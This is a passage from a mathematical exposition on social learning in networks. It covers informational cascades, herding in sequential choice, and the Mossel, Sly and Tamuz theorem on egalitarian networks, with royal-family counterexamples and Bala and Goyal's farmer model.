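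The third person would have chosen 1 with either signal, so the fourth learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position, as is the fifth. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade, and once it has started it lasts for ever, even if the choice is wrong. If people could see earlier signals instead of earlier choices, a long enough run of opposing signals would make them switch.

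With signals that are right with probability p, the queue ends in a wrong cascade with probability

(2 − p)(1 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

When people choose one after another, the chance that they settle on the wrong answer is about 37% for p = 0.6 and 25% for p = 0.7. With p = 0.6, the 101 people would be right 98% of the time if they voted on their first guesses, but only about 63% of the time if they chose one after another.

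A queue can also settle on the wrong choice when signals are not yes-or-no. Suppose the people in the queue have private beliefs spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, as on the grid. The public belief is the probability of S = 1 for somebody who has seen all the choices so far but has no signal of her own. It starts at 0.5. If everyone chooses 1, it rises to 0.6, 0.647, 0.671, 0.684 and so on, approaching 0.7 without reaching it. A person breaks the run only if her private belief is below one minus the public belief, which means below 0.4, then 0.353, then 0.329. Somebody with a private belief just above 0.3 could always break it, so no cascade ever starts. But dissent becomes rare so quickly that, if S = 0, there is still a chance of about 17% that everyone chooses 1.

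When somebody breaks a long run, the public belief falls back to about one half and a new run can begin. Eventually one run lasts forever, and the public belief approaches either 0.7 or 0.3. In both cases the action that looks better is correct with probability 0.7, so even an infinitely long queue settles on the wrong action with probability 0.3.

Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, proved in general that people in such a queue always end up in a herd, though not always in a cascade. They also showed that the herd can be wrong if and only if there is a limit to how strong a private signal can be. If private beliefs can come arbitrarily close to 0 and 1, somebody will eventually have a signal strong enough to break any wrong run.

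On the grid, the same signals lead everyone to the right action with probability 1. In the queue, even two people who are far apart are never independent, because both have built on the same early choices. On the grid everyone starts at the same time, so a herd can at first only be local. If each district could get stuck for ever on whatever its own early choices favoured, distant districts would do so independently, and some would be right and others wrong. Somewhere between a right district and a wrong one, two neighbours would then choose different actions for ever, which the agreement theorem rules out. Local herds therefore can't last for ever, and they can end because people on the grid can change their choices, whereas people in the queue choose only once.

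### Recent work on one-time choice

In the queue, learning requires much more of the signals than of the network. Kartik, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, studied queues in which people see only some of those ahead of them. The network needs "expanding observations": the chance that a newcomer sees nobody outside a fixed group of early choosers must shrink to zero. Seeing only the person directly ahead is enough to meet this condition. But if there are two states and people are to learn whatever probabilities they start from, signals must be able to bring a single person arbitrarily close to certainty. On the grid, any informative signal is enough, but the network must meet stricter conditions.

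With more than two states, the condition on signals is less strict. Suppose the state is 1, 2 or 3 and each signal is the state plus normally distributed noise. No signal can make anyone nearly certain that the state is 2, because a very high signal suggests 3 and a very low one suggests 1. People can still learn if, for any pair of actions, signals can make someone nearly certain that one is better than the other, a condition Kartik and colleagues call excludability. In their simulations with state 2, no signal could at first persuade anyone to choose the right action. People switched between the two wrong actions until the public belief had moved far enough for a signal to persuade someone to choose the right one.

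With more than two states, the starting probabilities can matter too. Chen (2026), in *Herding with Multiple States*, gives an example with one action that is right in states 1 and 3 and another that is right in state 2. If states 1 and 3 start out exactly equally likely, people may herd on the wrong action. From almost any other starting point they learn, unless they all choose the first action from the beginning. With two states and finitely many actions, a wrong herd is possible either from every starting point that gives both states a positive probability or from none.

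When signals are limited in strength and both options start out equally likely, people who choose in turn can still do well if some of them choose without seeing the others. Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, compare networks of three people with signals that are right 90% of the time. If the third person sees two people who chose independently, she is right 97.2% of the time. If the second person saw the first, this falls to 93.6%, because his choice no longer always reveals his signal. When very strong signals are fairly common, however, it helps if everyone sees all earlier choices, because a person who goes against a long run reveals that her signal was strong.

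Other work lets people choose in random order on a fixed network. Arieli, Sandomirskiy and Smorodinsky note in *On social networks that support learning* that people far away then rarely affect a decision. Influence can pass along a particular chain of five links, for example, only if its six people choose in the right order, which has a 1 in 720 chance. The rarity of distant influence plays much the same role as distance on the grid, and it allowed them to construct networks in which nearly everyone chooses correctly although nobody is more prominent than anybody else. Their standard is lower than the 2015 theorem's, since a small share of people may still be wrong.

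Guo, Xiong and Gao (2026) show in *Robust Sequential Learning in Random Order Networks* that any network on which people learn in random order must contain a set of people who don't watch each other, and that this set must get larger as the network grows. A network in which everyone watches everyone has no such set, but nearly everyone will choose correctly if a few members are given a growing number of contacts who watch nobody else.

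They also describe a network, with a fixed order of choice, on which better signals do harm. One person sees four independent choices and adds her own signal, so she goes with the majority of the five. Many others each see her choice, one independent choice and a signal of their own. If signals are right 75% of the time, her choice is right about 90% of the time, and an independent choice and a signal that both oppose it are together just strong enough to outweigh it. Others therefore sometimes contradict her, and people further along learn from the new information in their choices. If signals are right 85% of the time, her choice is right about 97% of the time, and the other two together no longer outweigh it. Everybody copies her, and the rest of the network is right only as often as she is, however large it grows.

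## Which networks guarantee that everyone learns?

The grid looks the same from every crossing, so one period T worked for all families. Few networks are this regular, but Mossel and colleagues show that two limits on who watches whom can take the place of this regularity.

### The egalitarian condition

A network is (d, L)-egalitarian if

- each agent watches at most d others, and
- whenever one agent watches another, a chain of at most L observations leads back from the person watched to the watcher.

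If all watching is mutual, L is 1. With L = 2, Ann may watch Ben although he does not watch her, as long as he watches somebody who does. These are the smallest values of d and L for five simple networks:

| Network | d | L |
|---|---|---|
| Endless row, each person watching both neighbours | 2 | 1 |
| Endless street grid | 4 | 1 |
| Ring of n people, each watching only the next | 1 | n − 1 |
| Star, where a centre and n others watch each other | n | 1 |
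| Clique of n people who all watch each other | n − 1 | 1 |

Every finite, strongly connected network satisfies the definition for some d and L, because we can take the largest numbers that occur in it. The definition therefore excludes networks only if they are infinite or if we fix d and L as networks grow. One choice of d and L covers rows and grids of every size. A one-way ring of ten people needs L = 9 and a ring of a million needs L = 999,999, so no single L covers all such rings. Stars and cliques need only L = 1 at any size, but the d they need grows without limit.

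Adding links can make a network fail. Suppose that everyone in the endless row also watches Ann. The largest number of people anyone watches rises only from two to three. But Ann still watches only her two neighbours, so the shortest path from her back to a person a thousand places away has a thousand links. Because the row is endless, no L is large enough for everyone.

Together, the two limits also restrict how many people can watch any one agent, which neither does alone. Everyone who watches Ann must be at the end of a chain of at most L observations that starts with her. She watches at most d people, they watch at most d² between them, and so on. So at most

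d + d² + … + d^L

people can watch her. For d = 10 and L = 3 that is 1,110. Conversely, if nobody watches more than 150 others and Ann has a million watchers, then at most 150 + 22,500 of them are within two links of her, and L must be at least 3. In their paper on myopic agents, Mossel and colleagues use the same argument with a slightly looser bound, L × d^L.

### The theorem

Fix the signal distributions, subject to the no-ties condition, a discount factor λ strictly between 0 and 1, and two positive whole numbers d and L. Theorem 1 of Mossel and colleagues then has a part for infinite networks and a part for finite ones:

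- On every strongly connected, (d, L)-egalitarian network with countably infinitely many agents, all agents learn with probability 1 in every equilibrium.
- For every ε > 0 there is an n such that, on every strongly connected, (d, L)-egalitarian network with at least n agents, all agents learn with probability at least 1 − ε in every equilibrium.

The number n may depend on the signals, λ, d, L and ε, but not on the network or the equilibrium. With d = 4 and L = 1, for example, the same n works for long rows, large grids and large irregular networks in which people have between one and four mutual contacts. The signals can be arbitrarily weak, provided they carry some information, and the agents can be arbitrarily patient, provided λ stays below 1.

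### The network as one agent sees it

The proof compares networks from the position of a single agent. An agent's view, which mathematicians call a rooted graph, is the network with that agent marked and everybody's name removed. Her picture of radius r consists of everybody she can reach in at most r links, with all the links among them. Two views match up to radius r if their pictures of radius r have the same shape, with the marked agents in the same place. The distance between two views is 2^(−r), where r is the largest radius at which they match, or zero if they match at every radius.

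In a row of 101 people, the person in the middle has 50 people on either side, so her view matches the endless row up to radius 50, and the distance is 2^(−50). Someone with only ten people on one side has a view that matches up to radius 10, a distance of about 0.001. The person at the end has one neighbour instead of two, so her view matches only at radius 0, and the distance is 1.

This way of measuring suits the problem because information travels one link per period. Suppose two views match up to radius r + 1, and people in matching positions within r links use the same strategies. Then the two marked agents are equally likely to be right in every period up to r, whatever the rest of their networks looks like. The extra link ensures that people r links away also have matching neighbours.

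A sequence of views converges if its members match a limiting view out to larger and larger distances. For example, as a row grows from 3 people to 5, 7 and so on, the view from its middle converges to the view from an endless row. Itai Benjamini and Oded Schramm developed this idea of local convergence for networks with mutual links, and Mossel and colleagues extended it to one-way links.

### Why these two limits?

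The grid has only one view. An endless row with one extra link has infinitely many, but everybody far enough from that link has the same view out to radius 100, so only finitely many views differ within that radius. Mossel and colleagues describe egalitarian networks as those with finitely many approximate views. More exactly, a strongly connected network is egalitarian, for some d and L, if and only if every infinite sequence of its views has a subsequence that converges to a view of a strongly connected network. Mathematicians call this property precompactness.

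To see that an egalitarian network has this property, we start with any infinite list of its views. A picture of radius 1 contains at most d + 1 people, so only finitely many are possible (at most twelve if d = 2), and at least one must occur infinitely often in the list. We choose one that does and keep only the views that have it. We then repeat this step on the remaining views for radius 2, radius 3, and so on, and take one view from each round. The views taken from round r onward all have the same picture of radius r, so the sequence converges.

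The limit is also strongly connected, because any link in it, together with its surroundings out to L links, appears in one of the views on the original list. In that view, a chain of at most L links leads from the end of the link back to its start, so the limit contains the same chain.

If a network has no cap on how many people an agent watches, we can list agents who watch at least one other person, at least two, at least three and so on. In a limit of their views, the marked agent would have to watch more people than any finite number, which the model does not allow. If instead there is no cap on the length of the way back, we can list agents who watch somebody from whom the way back takes at least one link, at least two, at least three and so on. In a limit, the marked agent watches somebody from whom no chain leads back. For example, as one-way rings grow, they look more and more like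 an endless one-way row, where everybody watches the next person and information never returns.

### Adding strategies, and why equilibria exist

Two agents with identical surroundings may still behave differently, because agents in an equilibrium need not all play the same strategy. Mossel and colleagues therefore add everyone's strategy to the view. Two of these enlarged views are close if the networks match out to a large radius and agents in matching positions within that radius use nearly the same strategies.

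Discounting makes an agent's expected payoff a continuous function of her view, so agents with close views have similar expected payoffs. Somebody more than T links away from Ann cannot affect her choices up to period T, and the periods from T on account for a share λ^T of her total payoff. This share is about 0.5% from period 50 on if λ = 0.9, and from about period 525 on if λ = 0.99. So a change in a distant part of the network, or in plans for the distant future, can alter Ann's expected payoff only slightly.

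It follows that a limit of equilibria is itself an equilibrium. If Ann could gain 0.01 in the limit by changing her strategy, then agents whose views are close enough to hers could gain almost 0.01 by making the same change, so their networks would not be in equilibrium.

Equilibria exist on infinite networks as long as each agent watches finitely many others, even without the egalitarian condition. For any agent, the people within n links of her form a finite network, and a theorem that Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber published in 1985 guarantees an equilibrium for the game on that network. Each agent's possible strategies form a compact set, so as n grows, some subsequence of these equilibria converges at every position in the infinite network. The limit is an equilibrium of the whole infinite game.

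Any infinite list of agents in a (d, L)-egalitarian network has a subsequence whose surroundings and strategies converge to those of a single agent in an equilibrium on some (d, L)-egalitarian network. The argument uses this convergence in place of the regularity of the grid.

### How one agent collects many independent estimates

In any equilibrium on an infinite egalitarian network with private beliefs spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, the action everyone settles on (taken to be 1 if nobody settles) is right at least 60% of the time, as on the grid.

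By some period r, Ann can guess the verdict with at most a 0.1% chance of error. What she knows then depends only on people within r links of her, so this finite group nearly determines the verdict for the whole infinite network.

Iris is far enough from Ann's group that nobody within t links of her belongs to it. Given the state, everything Iris knows in period t is independent of the group's signals and so nearly independent of the verdict. But she will also learn the verdict eventually, from her own actions, and it will give her a new estimate of the state that is nearly independent of everything she knew in period t.

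Iris may take far longer to learn the verdict than information takes to travel from Ann to her. The argument still holds, because the verdict only has to be independent of what Iris knew in period t. On the grid, by contrast, Gina and Hugo both had to settle before any information could pass between them.

One verdict provides only one new estimate, and the proof needs many. Mossel and colleagues get them by induction. They assume that in every equilibrium on every infinite (d, L)-egalitarian network, somebody has collected k − 1 nearly independent estimates by some period. To find an agent in Ann's network with k estimates, they take a sequence of agents further and further from Ann. Some of these agents' views converge to a view in an equilibrium on another infinite (d, L)-egalitarian network. By assumption, somebody in that limit network, say Jonas, has collected k − 1 estimates by some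 period t.

Ann's network therefore contains agents, as far from her as we like, whose surroundings match Jonas's almost exactly. Each can make the same calculations as Jonas, so each has k − 1 nearly independent estimates by the same period t. We can choose one whose surroundings out to t links do not overlap with Ann's group. When this agent later learns the group's verdict, it becomes her kth estimate.

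The induction works only because t does not grow with distance from Ann. On a network without the two limits, agents further from Ann might need longer and longer to collect their k − 1 estimates, and by then their information could include signals from Ann's group.

Estimates are nearly independent if they are δ-independent for some small δ, meaning that, given the state, the probability of any event involving them differs by at most δ from what it would be if they were fully independent. The errors add up. Suppose Iris's first k − 1 estimates are 0.001-independent. Ann's group determines the verdict up to an error of 0.001, which makes the verdict 0.002-independent of what Iris knew. Iris's own guess of the verdict also has an error of 0.001, which raises this to 0.004. All k estimates together are then 0.005-independent. We can make each error, and therefore the total, as small as we like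 by waiting longer and choosing somebody further away.

### From weak estimates to near certainty

The error bound for pooled guesses, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, needs only a small addition when the estimates are δ-independent. With k of them, each right with probability at least ½ + ε (so ε is again the margin over a coin toss), an agent can keep her error below

e^(−2ε²k) + δ.

If each estimate is right 60% of the time, ε is 0.1 and the first term is e^(−0.02k). This falls below 0.01 once k exceeds log(100)/0.02 ≈ 230.3, so 231 estimates are enough for 99% confidence, apart from the small δ. If each estimate is right only 50.1% of the time, about 2.3 million are needed. The induction provides any number of estimates, so the argument works even when signals are weak.

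A simple majority vote can be the wrong way to combine the estimates. An estimate that is right 60% of the time on average might be right 90% of the time if S = 1 and only 30% of the time if S = 0. Most such estimates favour 1 in either state, 90% if S = 1 and 70% if S = 0, so the agent should conclude that S = 1 only if more than 80% of them favour 1.

Suppose the verdict in Ann's network were right only 95% of the time. Somebody in the network would eventually have a few more than 231 nearly independent estimates, enough to be right 99% of the time. The verdict is the best guess anyone can make from everything she eventually learns, including those estimates, so it would also have to be right at least 99% of the time, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out every other probability below 1, so the verdict is right with probability 1. As on the grid, this excludes endless switching,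 so all agents learn.

Mossel and colleagues had earlier found a proof for myopic agents who watch each other mutually, which Mossel and Tamuz also present in their survey. The proof needs only three estimates. It starts with an infinite network of this kind on which agents are right least often in the long run. Suppose they are right 90% of the time there. Some agent on that network collects three nearly independent estimates, each right almost 90% of the time. The majority of three independent estimates that are each right 90% of the time is right 97.2% of the time, so agents on this worst network would do better than 90%, which is a contradiction. The only value that avoids this contradiction is 100%.

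### Finite networks

The result for finite networks follows from the one for infinite networks. Suppose the finite result fails for ε = 0.01. Then there are larger and larger (d, L)-egalitarian networks, each with an equilibrium in which the probability that all agents learn is below 0.99. If we mark one agent in each network, a subsequence of the marked views, with their strategies, converges to a view in an equilibrium on a (d, L)-egalitarian network. This limit network is infinite because a view of radius r contains at most 1 + d + … + d^r people, so it cannot contain all of a very large network.

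On the infinite network everybody learns with probability 1, so there is a period T in which the marked agent is right with probability above 0.998. Her chance of being right in that period depends only on the network and strategies within about T links of her. In large finite networks close to this limit, the marked agents are therefore right in period T with probability above 0.995. An agent does at least as well in the long run as in any single period, and by the agreement theorem everyone ends up with the same action or the same set of actions. All agents therefore settle on the right action with probability above 0.99, which contradicts the assumption. The bound drops from 0.995 to 0.99 to allow for agents who switch actions forever, which Mossel and colleagues do not rule out on finite networks.

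### What the theorem leaves open

This argument shows that bad equilibria cannot exist on arbitrarily large egalitarian networks, but not how large a network must be to rule them out. When private beliefs lie between 0.3 and 0.7, even a group that pools all its signals needs about a hundred people to be right 99% of the time, so n cannot be much smaller than that for ε = 0.01. There is no corresponding upper bound. Mossel and colleagues write that the rate may be interesting to study but that their techniques do not seem to apply. The theorem also doesn't bound how long learning takes. Later work on general networks, such as that of Huang and colleagues and *The Social Learning Barrier* (2025), studies speed, but in a different model where new signals keep arriving.

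The egalitarian condition is sufficient for learning but not necessary. One-way rings of growing size fail it for every fixed L, yet people in large rings do learn. A ring is like an endless one-way row until information has had time to travel all the way round. In such a row, a person's choices never affect what she sees, so everyone acts myopically. If they all follow the same rule, they are all right equally often in the long run. By the copying argument, each person must then settle on the same action as the person she watches.

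The whole row therefore settles on one action. However far ahead a person is, they settle on it without any information from the people behind them, so it cannot depend on the signals of any finite group. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, the state alone then determines the action. Since the action is right more than half the time, it must always be right. On a large enough ring, people are nearly certain to be right before information has gone all the way round. Patience makes little difference, because on a ring of n people the effect of an agent's choice takes n periods to come back to her, and by then discounting has made it negligible.

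Stronger signals also make the condition less important. In *Social Learning Equilibria*, Mossel, Mueller-Frank and colleagues (2018) studied infinite groups without specifying who watches whom. They proved that if signals can be arbitrarily strong and all but finitely many agents settle on the same action, that action is correct with probability 1. Combined with the agreement theorem, this means that with such signals everyone learns on every infinite, strongly connected network. If private beliefs lie between 0.3 and 0.7, their results guarantee only that the shared action is right at least 70% of the time. The egalitarian condition raises this guarantee to 100%.

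How people choose also matters. In a model Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, each person replaces her opinion with the average of her own and her neighbours', without reasoning about where those opinions came from. Mossel and Tamuz show that everyone converges to a weighted average of the first opinions, and that the group is right most often if all the weights are equal. If watching is mutual and everyone takes a plain average, a person's weight is proportional to the number of people she averages over, including herself.

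In a star with a thousand people around the centre, the centre then has about a third of the total weight. Suppose that first opinions are either 0 or 1, and are right 60% of the time. When the centre starts out wrong, the others contribute only about 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.4 towards the right answer, which is less than half, so the group ends up wrong. The group is therefore right only about 60% of the time, as often as the centre's first guess, however many people join. Myopic agents who use Bayes' rule do far better on the same star. The centre sees a thousand independent guesses, so she is almost certainly right in period 1, and the others copy her in period 2.

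For myopic agents, Mossel and colleagues need only the limit L. If some agents watch more and more people as networks grow, those agents are soon nearly certain of the state, and everyone else does at least as well in the long run. This can fail when agents are forward-looking, so the 2015 theorem also needs the limit d.

Mossel and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they were far from characterising the networks on which learning fails. They asked whether there is a simple geometric description of the infinite networks on which agents learn with probability 1. The economics bibliography IDEAS lists several dozen works that cite their paper. Judging by their titles, none of these works gives such a description, so the question still appears to be open.

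## How can a few people whom everyone watches mislead the whole network?

The one-way rings show that learning can still succeed when one of the two limits is broken. Mossel and colleagues also give examples in which it fails. In the simplest, which they call the royal family, everybody watches the same few people. If those few start out wrong, everyone else may follow them and never find out.

### The network

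Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015), in their *Supplement to "Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks"*, describe a network with two groups. The R royals all watch each other. The n members of the public stand in a chain, and each watches the people on either side and every royal. One royal, Louis, watches one member of the public, Kate. The number of royals is fixed, but the public can be any size, including infinite.

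The network is strongly connected. Every member of the public watches every royal directly, and a chain of observation leads from any royal to Louis, from Louis to Kate, and from Kate along the row to everybody else. The number of people anyone watches is also capped, since nobody watches more than R + 2 others.

The problem is the length of the paths from the royals back to the public, as in the row where everyone also watches Ann. Suppose Mona stands 1,000 places along the chain from Kate. Mona watches Louis directly, but the shortest path from him back to her goes through Kate and has 1,001 links. The longest such path grows with the size of the public, so no fixed L is large enough.

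### Why everybody copies a unanimous royal family

In the example, every private signal has a log-likelihood ratio between 1 and 2 in size. A signal of size 1 makes its recipient 73% sure of one state, and one of size 2 makes her 88% sure. Suppose that the sizes are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and that the signals treat the two states alike. A single signal is then right about 81.4% of the time. If someone follows her own signal, her choice shifts an observer's log-likelihood ratio by log(0.814/0.186) ≈ 1.47.

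Everybody follows their own signal in period 0. Suppose there are six royals and all choose 1. In period 1, Mona has seen all six choices, which together add 6 × 1.47 ≈ 8.84 to her log-likelihood ratio in favour of 1. Her own signal can subtract up to 2, and the first choices of her two neighbours in the chain can subtract 1.47 each, for a total of at most 4.95. Even then her log-likelihood ratio is about 3.9, so she is 98% sure that the royals are right, and she chooses 1.

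With only three royals, their choices would add 4.42, which is less than 4.95. Someone with a strong opposing signal and two neighbours on her side would then go against the royals, and her neighbours could learn something from that. So R has to be large enough to outweigh everything else that one person can know. For other signals within the same range, a first choice is worth between 1 and 2, so a unanimous family adds at least R and the opposing evidence is at most 6. More than six royals are therefore always enough to persuade a myopic agent. (Mossel and colleagues allow for only one neighbour outside the royal family, but the second only means that R must be somewhat larger.)

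Everybody else is in the same position as Mona or a stronger one. Everyone therefore chooses 1 in period 1 whatever their signal is, and because they all know this in advance, nobody learns anything from these choices. In period 2 each person knows only what she knew before, so she chooses 1 again, and the same happens in every later period.

None of these steps depends on whether the royals are right. If S = 0 and the public has a million members, about 814,000 of them choose the right action in period 0, and in period 1 nobody does. Together, their first choices contain more than enough information to show which action is right, but only the two people next in the chain see each one (and Louis also sees Kate's). Nobody sees enough of them to act against the royals, so the information spreads no further.

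### Why it pays nobody to deviate

The agents are forward-looking, so we also have to check that nobody wants to choose against her signal in period 0 to provoke an informative reaction. Mossel and colleagues require everyone to follow her signal in period 0 and leave later choices free. A variant of their existence theorem gives strategies that are mutually optimal among those that begin this way. If nobody would gain from a different first move, these strategies are an equilibrium of the original game.

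Nobody gains by acting against her signal, because she will see the royals' first choices in period 1 whatever she does. Even a royal sees the first choices of five others. These are independent and each is right 81.4% of the time, so their majority is wrong only 4.8% of the time. Acting against her signal can therefore help her only by removing an error that is already below 4.8%, and only from period 2 on. With λ = 0.9, this gains her at most 0.81 × 0.048 ≈ 0.039, which is less than the 0.1 × 0.46 = 0.046 or more that she loses, since even the weakest signal makes her 73% sure.

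Once the royals have all made the same choice, everybody is at least 98% sure that it is correct. With λ = 0.9, nobody experiments when she is more than about 90% sure, so they all keep copying that choice.

More patient agents will give up more for a small improvement, so more royals are needed to make the improvement negligible. Fifteen are enough for λ = 0.99. The probability that the royals' pooled first choices mislead falls exponentially as the number of royals, R, grows, so for every λ below 1 some R is large enough.

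### How often the royals are wrong

With these signals, the probability that all the royals start out wrong is about 1 in 24,000 (0.186⁶) for six royals and about 1 in 88 billion for fifteen. The public is misled equally often whatever its size, so the probability that everyone learns cannot approach 1 as n grows, and with an infinite public it is below 1. The theorem for egalitarian networks covers every equilibrium, so this one equilibrium is enough to show that its conclusion fails here.

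These probabilities are only lower bounds on the probability of failure, because a large wrong majority misleads people too. If λ = 0.99 and eleven of the fifteen royals start out wrong, the wrong choices outnumber the right ones by seven. The net effect is 10.3, which leaves at least 5.4 after subtracting the strongest possible opposing evidence. Everybody is more than 99% sure of the wrong action, and the same argument applies. The probability that at least eleven royals are wrong is about 6 in a million, roughly half a million times the probability that all fifteen are wrong. Smaller wrong majorities may also mislead everyone, but some people still act on their own signals, which makes it harder to work out what happens next.

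A chance of six in a million matters little in practice, but the example shows that the chance of error need not vanish as the network grows. The proof needs a larger royal family when agents are patient, and a larger family is less likely to start out all wrong. With myopic agents, four royals are enough, and all four are wrong about once in 830 times. Real people may do worse than either figure suggests. In the laboratory experiment *Learning in Networks* (2023), a royal family network was more likely to sustain a wrong consensus than the two other large networks tested.

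The royals matter because their first choices are the only ones that everybody sees, and because there are few of them. Their information is no better than anyone else's. If the number of royals grew along with the public, the chance that most of them start out wrong would shrink to zero. Arieli and colleagues discuss "celebrity graphs", in which many commoners watch a large but much smaller set of m celebrities, and each person chooses once, in random order. Nearly everyone chooses correctly, apart from the roughly 1/(m + 1) of commoners who happen to choose before any celebrity. But learning in such networks depends heavily on the celebrities, and it can fail if a small group of people is removed.

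### Why one link back repairs nothing

Louis's link to Kate makes the network strongly connected, so the agreement theorem applies, and everybody ends up agreeing, but on the wrong action. Without the link, the royals would never see anyone outside the family, and we might attribute the failure to the network not being strongly connected.

Louis learns Kate's first choice, which is worth 1.47, and weighs it against his own signal and what he learns from five other royals. From period 1 on, Kate copies the royals, so he learns nothing more from watching her. Information from the thousands of people beyond her could reach him only if each person in between acted on it, and none does. In their paper on myopic agents, Mossel and colleagues use a family of five and remark that this link rarely affects the outcome. They conclude that strong connectedness is too weak a requirement for learning.

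The proof for egalitarian networks fails here at the step that requires people whose choices are independent. On the grid, Gina and Hugo lived far apart, so they could choose for a long time without any common influence. In the royal family network, two people a million places apart in the chain are both one link away from the same royals, so their choices are independent only in period 0. The views are a second problem for the proof. As we move along the chain away from Kate, the views converge to one in which the royals watch only each other, and that network is not strongly connected.

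Adding a few more links from the royals to the public would not help either. If nobody watches more than eight others and every way back has at most three links, the earlier bound on watchers implies that at most 584 people can watch any one royal. Five of them are the other royals, so the public can have at most 579 members. For a larger public, somebody has to watch more people or some way back has to be longer.

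Suppose instead that Louis watched the whole public and everyone was myopic. Like the centre of the star, he would be almost certain of the state by period 1, and everyone would copy him in period 2, even if the other royals chose differently. The theorem does not guarantee that this would work with forward-looking agents, because Louis would watch more people than any fixed d allows.

### The original royal family

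Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal introduced the royal family in *Learning from Neighbours* (1998), in a model where people do see payoffs. They choose repeatedly and myopically, and they use Bayes' rule to learn from their own results and their neighbours'. But they draw no conclusions from their neighbours' choices. A farmer who sees her neighbour's harvest fail takes the failure into account, but if he then goes back to his old crop, she does not ask what he might have seen on other farms. Bala and Goyal made these assumptions to keep the model tractable.

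An example in the 1996 version of the paper, *Learning from Neighbors*, shows how such a society can go wrong. In it, everyone knows that an old crop succeeds in half of all seasons. A new crop succeeds 60% of the time if it is good and 40% of the time if it is bad. It is good, and all farmers start out 60% sure of that. Infinitely many farmers live in a row, and each sees the results of her own farm, the two next to it, and five particular farms that everybody sees, called the royal family.

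In the first season everyone plants the new crop. The five royals all fail with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If they do, every farmer sees those five failures and at most three successes, from her own farm and the two beside it. A failure multiplies the odds that the new crop is good by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, and a success multiplies them by 3/2. Her odds therefore fall from 1.5 to at most 1.5 × (2/3)² ≈ 0.67, or a probability of 40%. Every farmer goes back to the old crop. Its success rate is already known, so nobody learns anything more and nobody plants the new crop again, although it succeeded on 60% of all farms.

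In simulations with 100 people and between one and ten royals, Bala and Goyal found a probability of failure as high as 20%. For small royal families, this probability tended to rise with the number of royals, because one or two bad harvests are not enough to outweigh what people see nearby. If the royal family is removed from the infinite row, everyone ends up growing the new crop with probability 1, so more information about others can make a society worse off.

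Everybody plants the new crop in the first season whatever happens, so those choices carry no information, and farmers who did draw conclusions from choices would still give up. Myopia matters more here, because a patient farmer who was 40% sure of the new crop might plant it for another season or two to find out. In the version of Mossel and colleagues, agents are patient and draw every possible conclusion from what they see, but the royals can still mislead them.

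Bala and Goyal think such networks are common. Farmers see the farms around them and also a few large farms and research laboratories. Consumers talk to their friends, but they all read the same one or two consumer magazines.

### Neighbourhoods that do not overlap

Bala and Goyal call two people locally independent if they observe no one in common, counting each person as observing herself. In the row of farmers without a royal family, any two farmers at least three places apart are locally independent.

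Their main result on learning uses groups of such people. For a farmer in the row, the probability that the new crop's successes on her own farm never fall behind its failures is 1 − 0.4/0.6 = 1/3. The same is true of each of her two neighbours' farms, so it holds for all three with probability 1/27. In that case her confidence never drops below its initial 60%, and she plants the new crop for ever.

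In a connected society everybody gets the same payoff in the long run, by a copying argument like the one used earlier for agreement. If one farmer plants the new crop for ever, everybody else must end up planting it too. So the society fails only if every farmer misses out on this kind of luck. A ring of 300 farmers contains 100 who are locally independent of each other, so the probability of failure is at most (26/27)¹⁰⁰, or 2.3%. With 600 farmers the bound is about 0.05%, and with infinitely many it is zero.

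The general theorem requires an infinite group of locally independent people who each observe at most some fixed number of others and start out optimistic enough about the best action. It also relies on people ignoring what their neighbours' choices reveal. Otherwise, a neighbour's decision to give up could reflect bad news from further away, and a farmer's luck would no longer depend on three farms alone. A royal family rules out local independence because any two people observe the same royals.

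Local independence and the egalitarian condition both exclude a common source that everybody relies on, but local independence is less demanding because it allows people outside the independent group to watch a royal family. It is enough for Bala and Goyal's farmers because they produce new evidence every season, and one lucky neighbourhood can discover the truth for everyone. In the model of Mossel and colleagues, no new evidence arrives, so no neighbourhood can find the answer on its own.

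Bala and Goyal give an example in which only the farmers on the right half of an endless row watch the royals. The farmers on the left are enough to guarantee learning. Agents in the model of Mossel and colleagues also learn on this network, even though it is not egalitarian, since infinitely many people watch each royal. For somebody far out on the left, the network looks like an ordinary endless row until news from the right arrives. If she is far enough out, she is almost certain to be right before then. Everyone on a strongly connected network is equally likely to be right in the long run, so the people who watch the royals are almost certain to end up right as well.

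Bala and Goyal find that either of two conditions guarantees learning even when everybody watches the royals. The first is that, whatever the truth is, some people start out almost certain of it, so there is always somebody too confident to be discouraged by the royals' bad luck. The second is that a single result can be arbitrarily strong evidence for the best action, as with normally distributed harvests. The royals produce only a limited amount of bad news, and among infinitely many farmers who have nothing but the royals in common, somebody will have a harvest good enough to outweigh it. Arbitrarily strong signals would also prevent the royal family from misleading an infinite public in the model of Mossel and colleagues, where no signal is larger than 2.

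The strong evidence has to be able to favour the best action, though. Bala and Goyal also consider an action that always produces losses. A huge loss is strong evidence against the action, but even the smallest loss is only limited evidence in its favour. If there is a limit to how optimistic people are at the start, a large enough loss by a single royal can put everybody off the best action for ever.

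## Can patience stop a network from learning?

The royal family misleads everybody because the path back from the royals to the public is too long. Mossel and colleagues give a second example in which learning fails, where every path back is a single link but one agent watches a huge number of people. Learning fails there only if the agents are patient. This is surprising because it seems natural to blame impatience when people fail to learn. Huang and colleagues study forward-looking agents partly to find out how much impatience explains such failures.

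### Why myopic agents need no cap on contacts

In their paper on myopic agents, Mossel and colleagues prove that on every connected network of n people where watching is mutual, everyone learns with probability at least q(n). This bound depends only on the signals and n, so it is the same for a star, a clique and a grid, and it approaches 1 as n grows. The result still requires the no-ties condition, but it does not limit how many people anyone watches.

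Suppose Omar watches k people, and everyone is myopic. In period 0 each of the k has only a private signal to go on and chooses whatever it favours. Given the state, their choices are independent, and each is right with the same probability, which is above one half. By period 1 Omar is therefore wrong with probability at most

C₁ e^(−C₂k),

where C₁ and C₂ depend only on the signals. If private beliefs are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, the bound used earlier for pooled guesses shows that 231 contacts make him right at least 99% of the time.

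One such person is enough for the whole network, because by the imitation principle everyone is equally accurate in the long run, and at least as accurate as Omar was in period 1.

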